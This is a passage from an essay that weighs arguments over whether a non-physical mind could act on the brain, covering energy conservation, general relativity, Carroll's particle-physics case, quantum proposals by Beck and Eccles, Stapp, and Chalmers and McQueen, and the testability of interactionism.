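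The leftover term is zero wherever *k* stays the same, so energy is still conserved outside the brain. The equation for momentum has a similar term, which contains the rate at which *k* changes from place to place. A mind that acts as Lowe proposes therefore violates both conservation laws, as a mind that pushed on the brain directly would. Having the mind change the constants instead gives an interactionist no advantage, whether or not they accept Cucu and Pitts's answer.

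### An objection from general relativity

Two other defenders of interaction, Ulrich Mohrhoff and Collins, appealed to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Many physicists hold that the energy of a gravitational field has no definite location, and that general relativity therefore has no local law of energy conservation. If so, a mind that acted on the brain would not violate such a law. But Pitts (2019), in *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation*, argues that the theory makes interaction harder.

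Einstein's equations link the geometry of spacetime to matter, and the geometry obeys four identities that hold at every point whatever the matter does. Older theories let in an outside influence at the price of conservation. In general relativity the influence has to fit the identities as well. Pitts represents the mind's influence by a field *Ψ* with one value at each point and derives the condition

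*(δS/δΨ)·∂Ψ = 0*

The first factor measures how much the action *S* responds to a small change in *Ψ*, and the second describes how *Ψ* varies over space and time. One of them must be zero. If the second is zero, *Ψ* has the same value everywhere and always, and that value must be zero because minds do nothing in empty space. If the first is zero, *Ψ* either puts absurd restrictions on matter and gravity or obeys its own equation. In Pitts's example this is a wave equation, so if *Ψ* was zero before minds existed, it stays zero forever.

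With up to four such fields, none would be free to act on the brain. Pitts thinks that with about five, four could satisfy the identities and leave the fifth free to do so, but admits that counting fields in this way is crude. The strength of the objection then depends on how a soul could have acquired so many fields. Pitts finds this unlikely if souls evolved by chance but easy to accept if God designed them, and suggests that the objection is mainly a problem for people who believe in souls but not in God.

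A simpler way out may be to give the mental field a source. The wave field in Pitts's example has none, but in the toy law the term *h·s* represents the brain producing the pain. A field with a source need not stay at zero, just as radio waves appear when someone switches on a transmitter. If brain activity generated a mental field that obeyed the same kind of equation as other fields, that field would satisfy the identities. It would also carry energy, as Hart wanted. But instruments could not distinguish it from an ordinary field, and physicists have searched hard for such fields.

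### How closure became the standard view

The evidence for causal closure is largely that nobody has found such a field or any other special force in the body. Scientists did not always expect this result. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* recounts, the mechanical philosophers of the early seventeenth century held that matter moves only when other matter strikes it, which ruled out a soul that moves the body. But Newton's followers accepted many kinds of force, and some of them listed mental and vital forces alongside magnetism and gravity.

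Physicists accepted the conservation of energy in the middle of the nineteenth century. The principle still allowed mental forces, but only if they followed strict laws that kept them from adding to the total energy. Many people came to think that the mind stores energy and releases it in action, and the phrase "nervous energy" is left over from that idea. Belief in mental forces became a minority view only in the twentieth century, after physiologists had studied nerve cells in detail and found nothing that required forces unknown outside living bodies. From the 1950s, philosophers used this result to argue for physicalism.

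On this account, closure is an empirical discovery, and the evidence could have shown it to be false. It is less clear how much of that evidence counts against interactionism. Pitts points out that the nineteenth-century experiments refuted vitalists, who thought life itself needs special forces. Descartes thought the body is a machine and the soul acts only in the brain, so he would have expected energy to be conserved in the stomach and the elbows.

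Measurements of the brain's total energy are too coarse to rule out small gains from a mind. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so even an energy budget accurate to one part in a thousand would miss a gain of 0.01 watts, which is a great deal for a single cell. Butterfield rejects the energy objection and asks who knows how small the gains might be, but he accepts that interactionists need some argument that they would be small. Studies of single cells are better evidence. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley calculated the shape of a nerve impulse from the flow of sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane, leaving nothing for a mental influence to explain. However, they studied squid cells in a dish, so their result may not hold for cells in a living human brain.

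### Carroll's case from particle physics

Carroll, in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021), argues for closure without relying on physiology. The brain consists of particles that the Core Theory describes, and physicists know the range of energies within which that theory holds. Experiments have confirmed it for collisions in which particles exchange up to about 10¹¹ electron volts (one electron volt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt), whereas the chemistry of living things involves less than 10². Physicists would have to be wrong about the theory's range by a factor of more than a billion for it to fail in the brain because of the energies there.

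Undiscovered particles and fields could still exist, but according to Carroll, any that obeyed the usual rules of quantum field theory and interacted with ordinary matter strongly enough to affect a neuron would already have shown up in experiments. This is the main difficulty for a mental field that behaves like other fields.

Carroll argues that the physics tested in colliders, which study a few particles at a time, also applies to a brain, which contains about 10²⁷. In quantum field theory, each field responds only to what the fields are doing at the same point, so an electron obeys the same equations in a brain as in a rock. Particles in a brain are also sparse by the standards of particle physics. If we divided the brain into cubes about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ centimetres wide, a natural unit of length for an electron, there would be less than one particle for every 100,000 cubes.

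So the Core Theory makes a definite prediction about what any brain will do, and anyone who thinks that a mind makes a difference has to change the theory. Besides a change to the Born rule, which gives the probabilities of quantum measurements, Carroll considers letting the masses and charges of particles depend on a situation *S* that may include mental facts:

*mass → mass(S), charge → charge(S)*

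These values fix how fast chemical reactions run in the brain, so a mental state could change what a person says and does by altering them. This is in effect Lowe's proposal, and Carroll notes the same difficulty, that energy and momentum would not be conserved. He then asks whether a "mental sector" might make up the difference, which is in effect Hart's proposal. The main demand is that a proper theory specify what *S* is and what laws it obeys. An interactionist could reply that *S* is the intensity of the pain and that the second toy equation describes how it changes, but nobody has proposed how much a pain of intensity 2 would shift the charge of an electron.

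Carroll argues against mental states that belong to particles themselves, using the example of electrons that can be happy or sad. His argument leaves aside mental states that the physical facts fix completely, since those would change no prediction. If electrons had two moods, physicists would have to count twice as many states when predicting how electrons scatter, but their predictions already match experiments without the extra states. Chemistry would also change, because the innermost shell of an atom holds two electrons, one for each spin state, and with two moods it would hold four. A panpsychist could say that all electrons are happy, but then their happiness would make no difference to what they do.

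This seems decisive against electrons with moods that behave like spin, but it does not apply to *m*, which has one value for a whole person and gives no electron any extra states. Against something like *m*, Carroll argues from locality, the principle that the fields at a point are affected only by what is at that point. Carroll concedes that neither pure thought nor existing data can rule out a change in the laws, and that laws which apply only to large, complex collections of particles might never be detected in a collider. Carroll's objection is that such laws would overthrow the most basic principle of quantum field theory for the sake of something we understand far less well. That is a reason to think them unlikely, but the factor of a billion does not strengthen it, because that factor concerns the energy of the particles, whereas these laws would depend on their surroundings.

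### The lack of tests inside conscious brains

Carroll's critics have focused on where physicists have run their tests. Pitts says that a new term in the equations could be zero in a particle accelerator but not in a living brain, and he compares people who rely on accelerators to the drunk who looks for his keys under the street lamp. He also disputes Carroll's earlier remark that a soul acting on electrons would "overthrow everything we think we have learned about modern physics". Physicists can already calculate how quantum fields behave in a curved spacetime, whose influence on the fields varies from place to place, and the calculations still work.

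Page (2020) makes a similar point from within physics in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings*. Reading *The Big Picture* led Page to realise that "we have virtually no direct evidence" on whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. Few people do fundamental physics inside a living brain, because inanimate matter is much easier to work with.

Page also describes an effect that such experiments could look for, a signal that crosses the conscious part of the brain faster than light. A conscious experience seems to contain far more information than the few known fields could supply at a single point, so it presumably depends on many atoms at once. If whatever links atoms to experience also acts back on the atoms, it might carry such a signal between them. The signal would arrive ahead of light by about 10⁻¹⁷ seconds if the conscious part of the brain is a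 few nanometres wide, and by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds if it is ten centimetres wide. Page's rough guesses at the energy involved run from 10⁻²⁰ to 10³ electron volts, well within the range where colliders have confirmed the Core Theory. Collider experiments would not have found the effect, because it would occur only in conscious beings.

Page thinks the effect probably does not exist and nobody is likely to test for it soon. A test would have to time signals very precisely inside a living brain without harming the person. Page's hypothesis also gives up locality, as Carroll says any such theory must.

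"Virtually no direct evidence" may be a little too strong. Hospital scanners can identify chemicals in the brains of people who are awake, because atomic nuclei in different molecules respond to radio waves at frequencies around one part in a million apart. If being conscious changed the charge or mass of those nuclei by much more than that throughout a region of the brain, the readings would not match those from the same chemicals in a test tube. But a scanner averages over a huge number of cells, so it could miss the effect of a mind that acted on only a few of them.

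The disagreement between Carroll and Page therefore resembles the one about energy. Both know that the laws have held wherever anyone has tested them properly, and that hardly any of those tests were done in a conscious brain. Both expect the laws to hold there too, though Page is less confident. An interactionist has to expect them to fail there, and needs strong independent arguments for dualism to make that expectation reasonable.

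*Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics* (Simpson 2024) replies to Carroll without making any such bet. Simpson proposes that the universe as a whole has a mind and that the laws of physics express its power to move particles towards its goals. Mind would then be part of basic reality, while every known law stayed the same and physical closure held. Simpson argues that the alternatives are worse, since the laws must otherwise come either from a divine mind outside nature or from the minds of the people who formulate them. Even if Simpson is right, this does not help an interactionist about pain, because the known laws would still determine what the motor cells do and a person's pain would add no further push.

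### The first neuron in a voluntary action

Cucu, in *Turning the Tables* (2023), claims that neuroscience already favours interactionism. Before people start an action without an outside cue, activity rises first in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, then in several areas at the front of the brain, and finally in the motor cortex, the spinal cord and the muscles. One neuron usually makes another fire by releasing a chemical, but Cucu argues that the chain must start somewhere and that no research has specifically tried to explain what makes the first neuron fire faster.

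Cucu considers the possible physical causes and rejects them all. Signals from the senses take a different path through the brain. Hormones are too slow. Cells that fire by themselves, like the pacemaker cells of the heart, probably do not exist in the brain. A protein in the neuron might change shape and set off an impulse, but Cucu finds no likely source for the energy this takes. The known chemicals that could have this effect come from outside the body, and many are poisons. Chance collisions with unusually fast molecules are too rare. Cucu concludes that the energy probably comes from no physical source, as an interactionist who gives up conservation would predict.

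Cucu is right that nobody has traced a voluntary action back through every cell involved. Montero and Papineau overstated the evidence when they wrote in 2016 that physiologists had established that all physical effects have physical causes, "even in bodies and brains". But Cucu's list of rejected causes is unconvincing, because neuroscientists have recorded neurons that fire by themselves in several parts of the brain, including the basal ganglia, where Cucu's chain begins.

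Random events are not obviously too rare either. Cucu cites an estimate that each release site at the frog's nerve-muscle junction spontaneously releases its chemical signal once every 100 to 1,000 seconds, and says that one neuron may connect with up to 10,000 others. If each connection behaved like the frog's, a neuron with 10,000 of them would receive 10 to 100 spontaneous signals per second. Few of these signals would make the neuron fire on their own, but together they would keep its activity fluctuating.

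Such fluctuations might be enough to start a voluntary action. Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed in 2012 that constant fluctuations in brain activity influence when a voluntary action begins. If so, no first neuron is needed, because the brain is always active and its activity sometimes crosses a threshold. Cucu answers that the mind could cause the fluctuations. Perhaps it could, but the argument was supposed to show that physical causes are missing, and the fluctuations have plenty of possible physical causes.

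Cucu allows that researchers may yet find a physical mechanism, but holds that if energy appeared in a protein with no physical source, something non-physical must have supplied it. Ruling out a physical source would be hard. So far nobody has measured surplus energy in a neuron, and neuroscientists who did would have to look for an unseen physical explanation, as Pauli did for the energy missing from radioactive decay.

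## Proposals in which the mind acts on quantum events

Cucu looked for the mind's influence in missing energy, but no neuroscientist has yet found that any is missing. Other interactionists propose that the mind influences events that physics leaves partly to chance. Quantum mechanics often gives only the probabilities of the possible outcomes, so a mind that influenced the outcome would not have to overrule a law about what must happen. Mohrhoff writes in *The Physics of Interactionism* that the astronomer Arthur Eddington was probably the first to suggest this publicly, in 1935.

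Physicists describe a quantum system with a wave function, which assigns a number called an amplitude to each possible result of a measurement. Until someone measures the system, its wave function changes deterministically according to the Schrödinger equation, and the system can be in a superposition, a combination of states with different values of the same quantity. But a measurement always has a single result. In the textbook account, the wave function then collapses to a state with the measured value. By the Born rule, the probability of each result is the square of the size of its amplitude, so a result with an amplitude of 0.5 has a probability of 0.25.

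The mind could change the probabilities of quantum outcomes, or it could trigger collapse without changing them. In either case, a full proposal would specify what the mental quantity is, what it acts on, what an experimenter would observe, and why the quantity counts as mental.

### Shifting the odds

Carroll gives a general form for a rule that lets the mind shift the odds. The Born rule is

*p(a) = |ψₐ|²*

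where *p(a)* is the probability of outcome *a* and *ψₐ* is its amplitude. The new rule would be

*p(a) = f(ψₐ, Mₐ)*

where *Mₐ* is some mental feature of the situation. Suppose that a nerve ending has a probability of 0.25 of releasing its chemical signal, and that an intention doubles the weight of this outcome. The weights are then 0.5 for release and 0.75 for no release, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6.

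Such a rule might never show up in experiments on equipment that isn't conscious. But Carroll regards it as a "wild modification" of physics, not a loophole in it. Carroll asks what laws the mental feature obeys, as with masses and charges that depend on mental facts, and here also asks for the exact form of *f*.

The rule could also break the ban on faster-than-light signals. Physicists can prepare two distant particles so that whenever one turns out "up", the other turns out "down". If someone could will the nearby particle to come out up more than half the time, a colleague far away would find down more than half the time, with no delay. An interactionist would have to accept such signals or explain why the mind never affects particles linked in this way.

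### Beck and Eccles on the synapse

The physicist Friedrich Beck and the neurophysiologist John Eccles proposed in 1992 that the mind changes probabilities at synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. They took the general idea from the physicist Henry Margenau. In *The effect of silent thinking on the cerebral cortex*, Eccles quotes Margenau's description of the mind as a nonmaterial field whose "closest analogue is perhaps a probability field" and which needs no energy to act on the brain.

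When a nerve impulse reaches a bouton, the swelling at the end of a nerve fibre, a tiny sac called a vesicle may release a chemical that affects the next cell. This release, or exocytosis, happens completely or not at all. Mohrhoff gives its probability as about a quarter to a third. Beck and Eccles assumed that quantum chance determines whether it happens. In their model, something that behaves like a particle meets an energy barrier, and its wave function spreads to both sides within femtoseconds (units of 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). If it ends up on the far side, the vesicle releases its chemical. An intention raises the probability of release during this brief period. Beck and Eccles (1998), in *Quantum Processes in the Brain*, describe the trigger as the transfer of an electron in the membrane of the synapse.

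One vesicle has far too little effect to move a finger, so Eccles supposed that an intention acts on a whole dendron, a bundle of about 200 neurons with thousands of boutons on each. If impulses reach 400,000 boutons, and each independently has a 0.25 chance of releasing its chemical, about 100,000 will do so, give or take a few hundred. A mind that raised the chance only to 0.26 would add about 4,000 releases, which is well beyond that chance variation, so anyone able to count the releases would notice the change.

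Beck and Eccles's proposal requires the unpredictability of exocytosis to come from quantum indeterminacy. If exocytosis is unpredictable only because the motion of molecules is too complicated to follow, the outcome is already settled and the mind has nothing to decide. The review *Quantum biology* gives the proposal some support, since it reports that tunnelling, in which a particle passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb, can affect the release of transmitters. That makes a quantum trigger more plausible, but it doesn't show that the probability of release varies with a person's intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* notes that quantum events certainly occur in the brain, and that the dispute is over whether they matter for mental activity.

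In 1970 Eccles hoped that the mind could start a nerve impulse by moving vesicles within the limits of the uncertainty principle. Under this principle, the uncertainty in a system's energy multiplied by the time involved is at least about 5 × 10⁻³⁵ joule-seconds, and a mental push would have to stay below this figure. The biologist David Wilson criticised the idea in 1999. According to Burns (2012), in *The Action of Consciousness and the Uncertainty Principle*, Wilson found that moving a vesicle exceeds the limit, as does every other way of starting an impulse that he examined. The limit would let a mind lend the energy needed to break one chemical bond, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, for only 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, roughly a hundredth of the time that atoms in a molecule take to vibrate once.

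Wilson's criticism is less damaging to the 1992 model, in which the mind only changes the probability of a chemical release that could have happened anyway and does not move the vesicles. But Mohrhoff's objection applies to changed probabilities too. If an intention to bend a finger reliably bends it, then across many identical brains, some vesicles must release their chemical more often when the intention is present than the same vesicles do when it is absent. Physical laws fix these frequencies, so a mind that changes them is changing the laws. Shifts that cancelled out over many cases would leave the laws intact, but they would not reliably bend the finger.

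Mohrhoff adds that the mind could change the particle's chance of crossing the barrier only by changing the barrier itself. Physicists would represent this change as an extra contribution to the electromagnetic field. If so, quantum chance gives the interactionist very little advantage over a mind that exerts an ordinary force. Carroll likewise sees no relevant difference between mental properties that alter collapse and those that alter the forces. Anastopoulos, who puts mental variables directly into the rule for probabilities, points out that this framework would work even if matter obeyed classical physics.

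Beck and Eccles specify what the mind acts on, and an experimenter could in principle check whether the release rate rises with intention. They are vaguer about the mental quantity that does the acting. Eccles called the units of the mind psychons, but the model has no formula for how strong an intention must be to raise the probability from 0.25 to 0.26. The model also works equally well whether or not psychons involve any experience. Mohrhoff reports Chalmers's remark that their experiential qualities are irrelevant to the causal story.

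### Wigner's friend

The other approach keeps the Born rule and lets the mind trigger the collapse. In the textbook account, measurement causes collapse, but physicists have never agreed on what counts as a measurement. In 1961 Eugene Wigner proposed that collapse happens when a conscious being observes the result. Suppose that a friend of Wigner's watches for a flash of light that may or may not appear. If only the Schrödinger equation applied, the friend would enter a superposition of having seen the flash and not having seen it, and would stay in it until Wigner asked. Wigner thought it absurd that the friend had been in "a state of suspended animation" until then, and concluded that the equation does not hold for conscious beings.

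Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, explore, without endorsing, the idea that consciousness causes collapse. They point out that physicists often reject this idea because it is dualist, while philosophers often reject dualism because physics seems to leave a non-physical mind nothing to do. Causing collapse would give such a mind something to do, so neither reason counts against someone who accepts both views. This is a good reply to the two objections, but it gives no positive reason to believe either view. Physicists have several accounts of measurement that give minds no special role. In the many-worlds interpretation, for example, the wave function never collapses.

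In Wigner's version the quantity is consciousness, which is either present or absent. It acts on the observer's brain and, through the brain, on everything linked to it, including the detector and the light. This quantity is clearly mental. But the philosopher David Albert objected in 1992 that the predictions depend on which things are conscious, and Wigner gave no way to tell whether, for example, a mouse is. The definite readings people see on measuring instruments don't settle the question, because on Wigner's view a reading would also be definite by the time a person had looked at it.

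### Stapp and the quantum Zeno effect

In *Quantum Interactive Dualism*, Stapp gives the mind a more active part. Different properties of a quantum system can be measured, such as where a particle is or how fast it is moving. In Stapp's theory, the observer's mind chooses which property to measure, and the Born rule gives the probability of each result. The brain contains many superpositions to which this choice could apply. Closer to Truth's *Beck-Eccles's Quantum Processes in the Synapse* quotes Stapp's example of a calcium ion that may or may not hit the site that triggers exocytosis, so a complete description must include both possibilities.

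It may seem that someone who chooses only the questions can't control the answers. But the timing of the questions matters, because of the quantum Zeno effect. Suppose that a system left alone would change from state A to state B in one second, passing through superpositions of the two on the way. If someone checks it only at the end, it is always in B. If someone checks it at regular intervals, each check collapses it, usually back to A, and the change has to begin again:

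| Checks in one second | Chance that every check finds A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 100 | 97.6% |

These figures come from the unmodified Born rule. If a change takes the system through a total of 90°, each of *n* checks finds A with probability cos²(90°/*n*), and multiplying the *n* probabilities together gives the figures in the table. Stapp uses the effect to explain willpower. In his account, a person making an effort asks the same question repeatedly, which holds a pattern of brain activity in place until the body acts on it.

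The weak point of Stapp's theory is its account of the mind that asks the questions. Unlike the toy model of the hand in hot water, the theory has no law for how the mind changes. The mind's choices are free in the sense that neither a law nor a random variable in the theory fixes them. *Mind, Unspecified* (2005) objects that such a mind is a cause without causes of its own, and that Stapp elsewhere grants that incentives lead to effort, which suggests that effort does have causes. Without a law for effort, an experimenter could predict only that brain patterns last longer when people try harder, which physicalists who study attention would also expect. The quantity counts as mental because Stapp describes it in everyday mental terms, such as choice, attention and effort.

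### Why consciousness must be able to superpose

Stapp relies on the quantum Zeno effect, but the same effect rules out the simplest version of Wigner's idea. In that version, consciousness can never be in a superposition, so the wave function collapses whenever one would otherwise form. Chalmers and McQueen show that this has the same effect as continuously measuring a person's conscious state. The more often the state is measured, the less it can change, and under continuous measurement it can't change at all. Nobody could wake up from a nap, and a universe that began without consciousness would never acquire any.

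Chalmers and McQueen therefore let consciousness enter superpositions, but these are unstable and collapse faster the more the possible experiences differ. To measure that difference, they use the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. The theory assigns each system a number, Φ, that measures how much the system's parts influence one another beyond what they would do separately.

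The simplest system with any Φ consists of two switches, A and B, that copy each other at every step. If A is on and B is off, then a moment later A is off and B is on. Someone who knows A's present state can be certain of B's next state, and someone who ignores A has to give on and off an even chance. Getting from one set of probabilities to the other means shifting half of the probability, so A gets a weight of 0.5, and B gets the same. To find Φ, one then cuts a connection and measures how far this alters what can be inferred from each switch about the system's past and its future. The distance here is 0.5 in each direction, which gives

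*Φ = 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1*

If A and B did not interact, Φ would be zero. According to the theory, the linked pair is conscious to a degree of 1, unless it belongs to a larger system with a higher Φ.

The easiest way to connect Φ with collapse is to make collapse more likely as the amount of integrated information grows. Kobi Kremnizer and André Ranchin proposed a model of this kind in 2015, in which systems collapse to definite positions. Chalmers and McQueen object that an experience would then affect the world only through its amount of integrated information. They also reject the idea that collapse settles the value of Φ. If a screen in a dark room is in a superposition of showing green and showing blue, the person watching enters a superposition of seeing green and seeing blue. The two experiences presumably have the same Φ, so nothing makes this superposition collapse.

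Okon and Sebastián (2018) nevertheless develop a model based on Φ in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model*. According to Chalmers and McQueen, they reply to the example that a brain interacts with its surroundings in so many ways that two different experiences are extremely unlikely to have exactly the same Φ. That may be true of brains, but the pair of switches has a Φ of 1 both when only A is on and when both are off, so the problem can arise.

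Chalmers and McQueen use a richer description from the same theory, called a Q-shape. It records the weight of each part of the system and the probabilities that the part's present state implies for past and future states. The two states of the switches have the same Φ but different Q-shapes. Seeing green and seeing blue also have different Q-shapes, if the theory is right that every difference in experience goes with a difference in Q-shape.

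### How the collapse works

For the collapse itself, Chalmers and McQueen adapt a model by the physicist Philip Pearle, who compared it to gambling. Two players have $60 and $40 and bet a dollar at a time on a fair coin until one of them has everything. The player who starts with $60 wins 60 per cent of the time. In the same way, the probabilities of the possible outcomes in a superposition drift up and down at random until one reaches 1, and each outcome wins as often as the Born rule requires. The general equation is

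*dψ = [−iH dt + √λ·(A − ⟨A⟩) dW − ½λ·(A − ⟨A⟩)² dt] ψ*

The first term is the ordinary Schrödinger evolution. *A* now stands for the quantity that collapse makes definite, ⟨*A*⟩ is its average in the present state, *dW* is a small random step, and *λ* sets the speed of collapse. When the quantity already has a definite value, *A* − ⟨*A*⟩ is zero and only the first term is left.

As a simplified example, a pain can be represented by one number instead of a whole Q-shape. If someone is in a superposition of a pain of 2 and a pain of 8, with equal probabilities, the average is 5, each possibility is 3 away from it, and the last term contains 3², or 9. For a superposition of 4.9 and 5.1, the same term contains 0.01, so the collapse is 900 times slower. *λ* has to be low enough that people can wake up and high enough that they don't spend long in superpositions of very different experiences. Chalmers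 and McQueen do not propose a value.

Chalmers and McQueen count it as a significant drawback of their proposal that people would often be in slight superpositions of experiences. They think a superposition of a pain of 2 and a pain of 8 might be a further kind of experience that nobody could notice, because noticing it would help to collapse it. It would differ from a pain of 5 and from two pains at once, which are ordinary experiences that a person could report. They suggest using the idea for now and asking later what it means, as physicists have done with superpositions of matter.

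On this theory, pain influences behaviour because the collapse to a definite pain also makes the brain state definite, and the person then says "that hurts" or pulls a hand out of the water. Under the coupling *g·m*, by contrast, a stronger pain pushes the motor cells harder. In the collapse theory, the difference between the *possible* pains sets the speed of the collapse, and the Born rule sets the odds of each pain. The hand is no more likely to come out than if something unfelt had triggered the same collapse. Chalmers and McQueen accept most of this objection. They mention that experiences of choosing might bias the odds towards intelligent actions, a case of Carroll's modified Born rule, but they do not find the idea attractive.

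### Tests on molecules, switches and people

Chalmers and McQueen's theory makes different predictions from standard quantum mechanics. The parts of a superposition can interfere, as waves do when they reinforce or cancel each other, and this interference disappears after a collapse. An experimenter can therefore put a system into a superposition, isolate it completely from its surroundings, and check whether it still shows interference. If it doesn't, something about the system has caused a collapse. In 2019 physicists found interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms, which suggests that systems this simple don't collapse quickly.

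A more direct test would be to build the pair of switches in a quantum computer, put it into a superposition of two states with different Q-shapes, and look for interference. A 2016 experiment came close. It used a quantum version of a gate that swaps two bits if a third bit is on, and the superposition of swapping and not swapping survived. But the two bits did not feed back into each other, so their Φ was probably zero and the theory predicted no collapse. Chalmers and McQueen suggest using trapped ions, in which two quantum systems can act on each other without any measurement in between.

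They expect the test to go against the simplest version of their theory, and think it would be foolhardy to bet that quantum computers will fail to produce such superpositions. If the test does go against it, a defender could say that consciousness starts only above some threshold of Φ, that the collapse is slower than expected, or that integrated information theory is wrong. Each reply is reasonable, but a threshold chosen only to fit the last experiment's result would deserve little trust.

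The decisive experiment would put an isolated person into a superposition of two experiences. Interference would be strong evidence against the idea that consciousness collapses the wave function, and its absence would suggest that people do cause collapse. Chalmers and McQueen admit that this experiment may never be possible, and consider simulating a brain on a quantum computer instead. But if the simulation showed interference, a defender of the idea could say that collapse needs living tissue.

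Experiments unrelated to minds have also produced evidence about collapse. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2026) reports that tests have narrowed the range of values for which the best-known collapse models could still be true, so much that it would seem "a little conspiratorial" if the actual values lay in what remains. In those models, which include Pearle's, collapse depends on mass, so the tests don't directly limit collapse that depends on Q-shapes, but they do make the borrowed mechanism look less promising. Kent nevertheless expects physicists to find something beyond quantum theory one day, and takes seriously a proposal to use a quantum computer to look for deviations from quantum theory caused by consciousness.

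Other models are much further from a test. *The theory of psychic quanta* describes units of a psychic field that connect with the brain by "quantum-informational resonance" wherever a living thing is coherent enough, and it counts plants and microorganisms as candidates. To test this, an experimenter would need a number for how much coherence is enough and a law for the resonance. In the collapse theory, *λ* and the Q-shapes fill these roles.

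### From integrated information to experience

In Chalmers and McQueen's theory, the quantity is the Q-shape, which acts on the brain's wave function, and an experimenter would observe a loss of interference. What makes the quantity mental is less obvious. Calculating Φ or a Q-shape requires only a table of which states follow which, so an engineer could do it for the two switches without having an opinion on whether they feel anything.

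Proponents of integrated information theory therefore need a further claim, that any system with a given Q-shape has an experience with the same structure. Chalmers and McQueen say that claims of this kind are "far from obviously correct". There is some evidence for a link in humans, because rough, measurable substitutes for Φ rise and fall with how conscious people are. But nobody can calculate Φ itself for a brain, and a correlation in people doesn't show that two switches have experiences. The structure might also leave out how an experience feels, since it might stay the same if red and green were swapped, as in Anastopoulos's argument about colours.

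Someone who accepts the link can still read the theory in two ways. A materialist can say that having an experience is nothing more than having a certain Q-shape, and that a basic law of physics makes superpositions of Q-shapes collapse. A dualist can say that the experience is something further which resists superposition, and that the physical Q-shape collapses because a law makes it match the experience. Chalmers and McQueen concede that no experiment could distinguish these readings if Q-shape and experience match perfectly. They suggest that a dualist might prefer the second reading because a basic law should involve a basic property, and because consciousness then does something, as most people believe it does. The first reason works only for someone who already thinks that consciousness is basic. The second has more general appeal, but a materialist can also say that consciousness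 does something, since on the materialist reading consciousness causes the collapse.

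## When the claim can be tested and when it cannot

According to step 5 of the argument, a dualist who can't define the mental holds a view that either is untestable or adds nothing. Whether interactionism is testable depends on how much its defenders say about the mind's influence on the brain.

The usual standard comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable. It has to make predictions that run a real risk of being shown wrong by observation. In practice, refutations are seldom conclusive. Wilson and Shadish explain in *On Blowing Trumpets to the Tulips* that when a prediction fails, its defenders can say the experiment did not create the right conditions or did not measure the right thing. Sometimes they are right. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Adams and Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and inferred that an unseen planet was pulling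 on it, and Neptune was then found.

### From a stated effect to an undetectable one

Suppose a nerve ending releases its chemical after half of the impulses that reach it. An interactionist might say that the probability of release rises to 0.51 when the person is in pain. Anyone able to count the releases could test this. If the proportion stayed at 0.50 over enough impulses while the person was in pain, the claim would almost certainly be false.

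A more cautious interactionist might claim only that pain has some influence somewhere in the brain. A successful search would confirm this, but no finite number of failed searches could refute it, because the influence might be in cells that nobody has recorded. Even recording every cell would not refute it, since the claim sets no minimum size for the influence.

An interactionist might also say that the pain decides whether each release happens, but always so that the statistics exactly match what physics predicts. No physical test could count for or against this, provided that the statistics include correlations as well as totals. Suppose that someone wants a release on 500 occasions, wants none on 500 others, and gets their wish every time. The total is 500 releases out of 1,000, as physics predicts, but an experimenter who sorted the occasions by what the person said they wanted would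 find 500 releases in the first group and none in the second. To escape every test, the mind's choices would have to be unrelated to anything anyone could record, including what the person later says and does, so the pain could not make it any more likely that the hand comes out of the water.

### The price of a smaller effect

Interactionists who predict a probability of 0.51 and don't find it can say that the true figure is 0.501. The new claim is still testable, but the test is much more expensive. To tell a probability of 0.5 + *d* from one of 0.5, an experimenter needs about

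*n = 1.96/d²*

trials. This is for a test that wrongly reports an effect 5 per cent of the time when there is none, and detects a real one 80 per cent of the time. (Such a test needs *d* to be about 2.8 standard errors, and one standard error is 0.5/√*n*.)

| Probability to tell from 0.50 | Trials | Time at one trial every ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 200 | 33 minutes |
| 0.51 | 19,600 | 54 hours |
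| 0.501 | 1.96 million | 227 days |
| 0.5001 | 196 million | 62 years |

Detecting an effect ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many trials. These figures also assume the experimenter knows that the probability without pain is exactly 0.5. In a brain, the experimenter would have to measure that probability too, which roughly quadruples the total number of trials.

An interactionist who proposes smaller effects, which are harder to detect, also makes it harder to explain how the mind moves the body. In Beck and Eccles's model, with impulses reaching 400,000 nerve endings, a rise of 0.01 in the probability of release would be easy to distinguish from chance variation. A rise of 0.0001 would add only 40 releases, too few to distinguish from chance, so it could not reliably bend a finger. Muscles, like experimenters, can respond reliably only to a difference that exceeds chance variation.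 If the mind acted on more nerve endings, a smaller shift in probability would be enough. But anyone who says that pain reliably moves the hand must accept some minimum shift, and could calculate it.

### Wishing at random-number generators

Most experiments on whether minds can influence chance events have used machines. A random-number generator produces a stream of 1s and 0s from an unpredictable physical process, and a participant tries to make one digit come up more often by wishing. Bösch, Steinkamp and Boller (2006), in *Examining psychokinesis*, combined 380 studies of this kind and found a very small but statistically significant effect, which tended to be larger in smaller studies. Their simulation showed that researchers could have produced this pattern simply by publishing their successes more often than their failures.

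Even the direction of the effect depends on the method of averaging. If we assume that every study measured the same effect, and so give the biggest studies the most weight, the average proportion of hits is 0.499997, slightly below chance. If we assume that the effect may differ from study to study, the average is 0.500035. Wilson and Shadish point out that both figures are statistically significant, in opposite directions. In 137 of the studies, the researchers also ran the generator with nobody trying to influence it. The average for these runs was 0.499978, which is seven times as far from a half as the first figure, although the runs were too short for the difference to be significant. A slight fault in the equipment or the analysis could account for effects this small.

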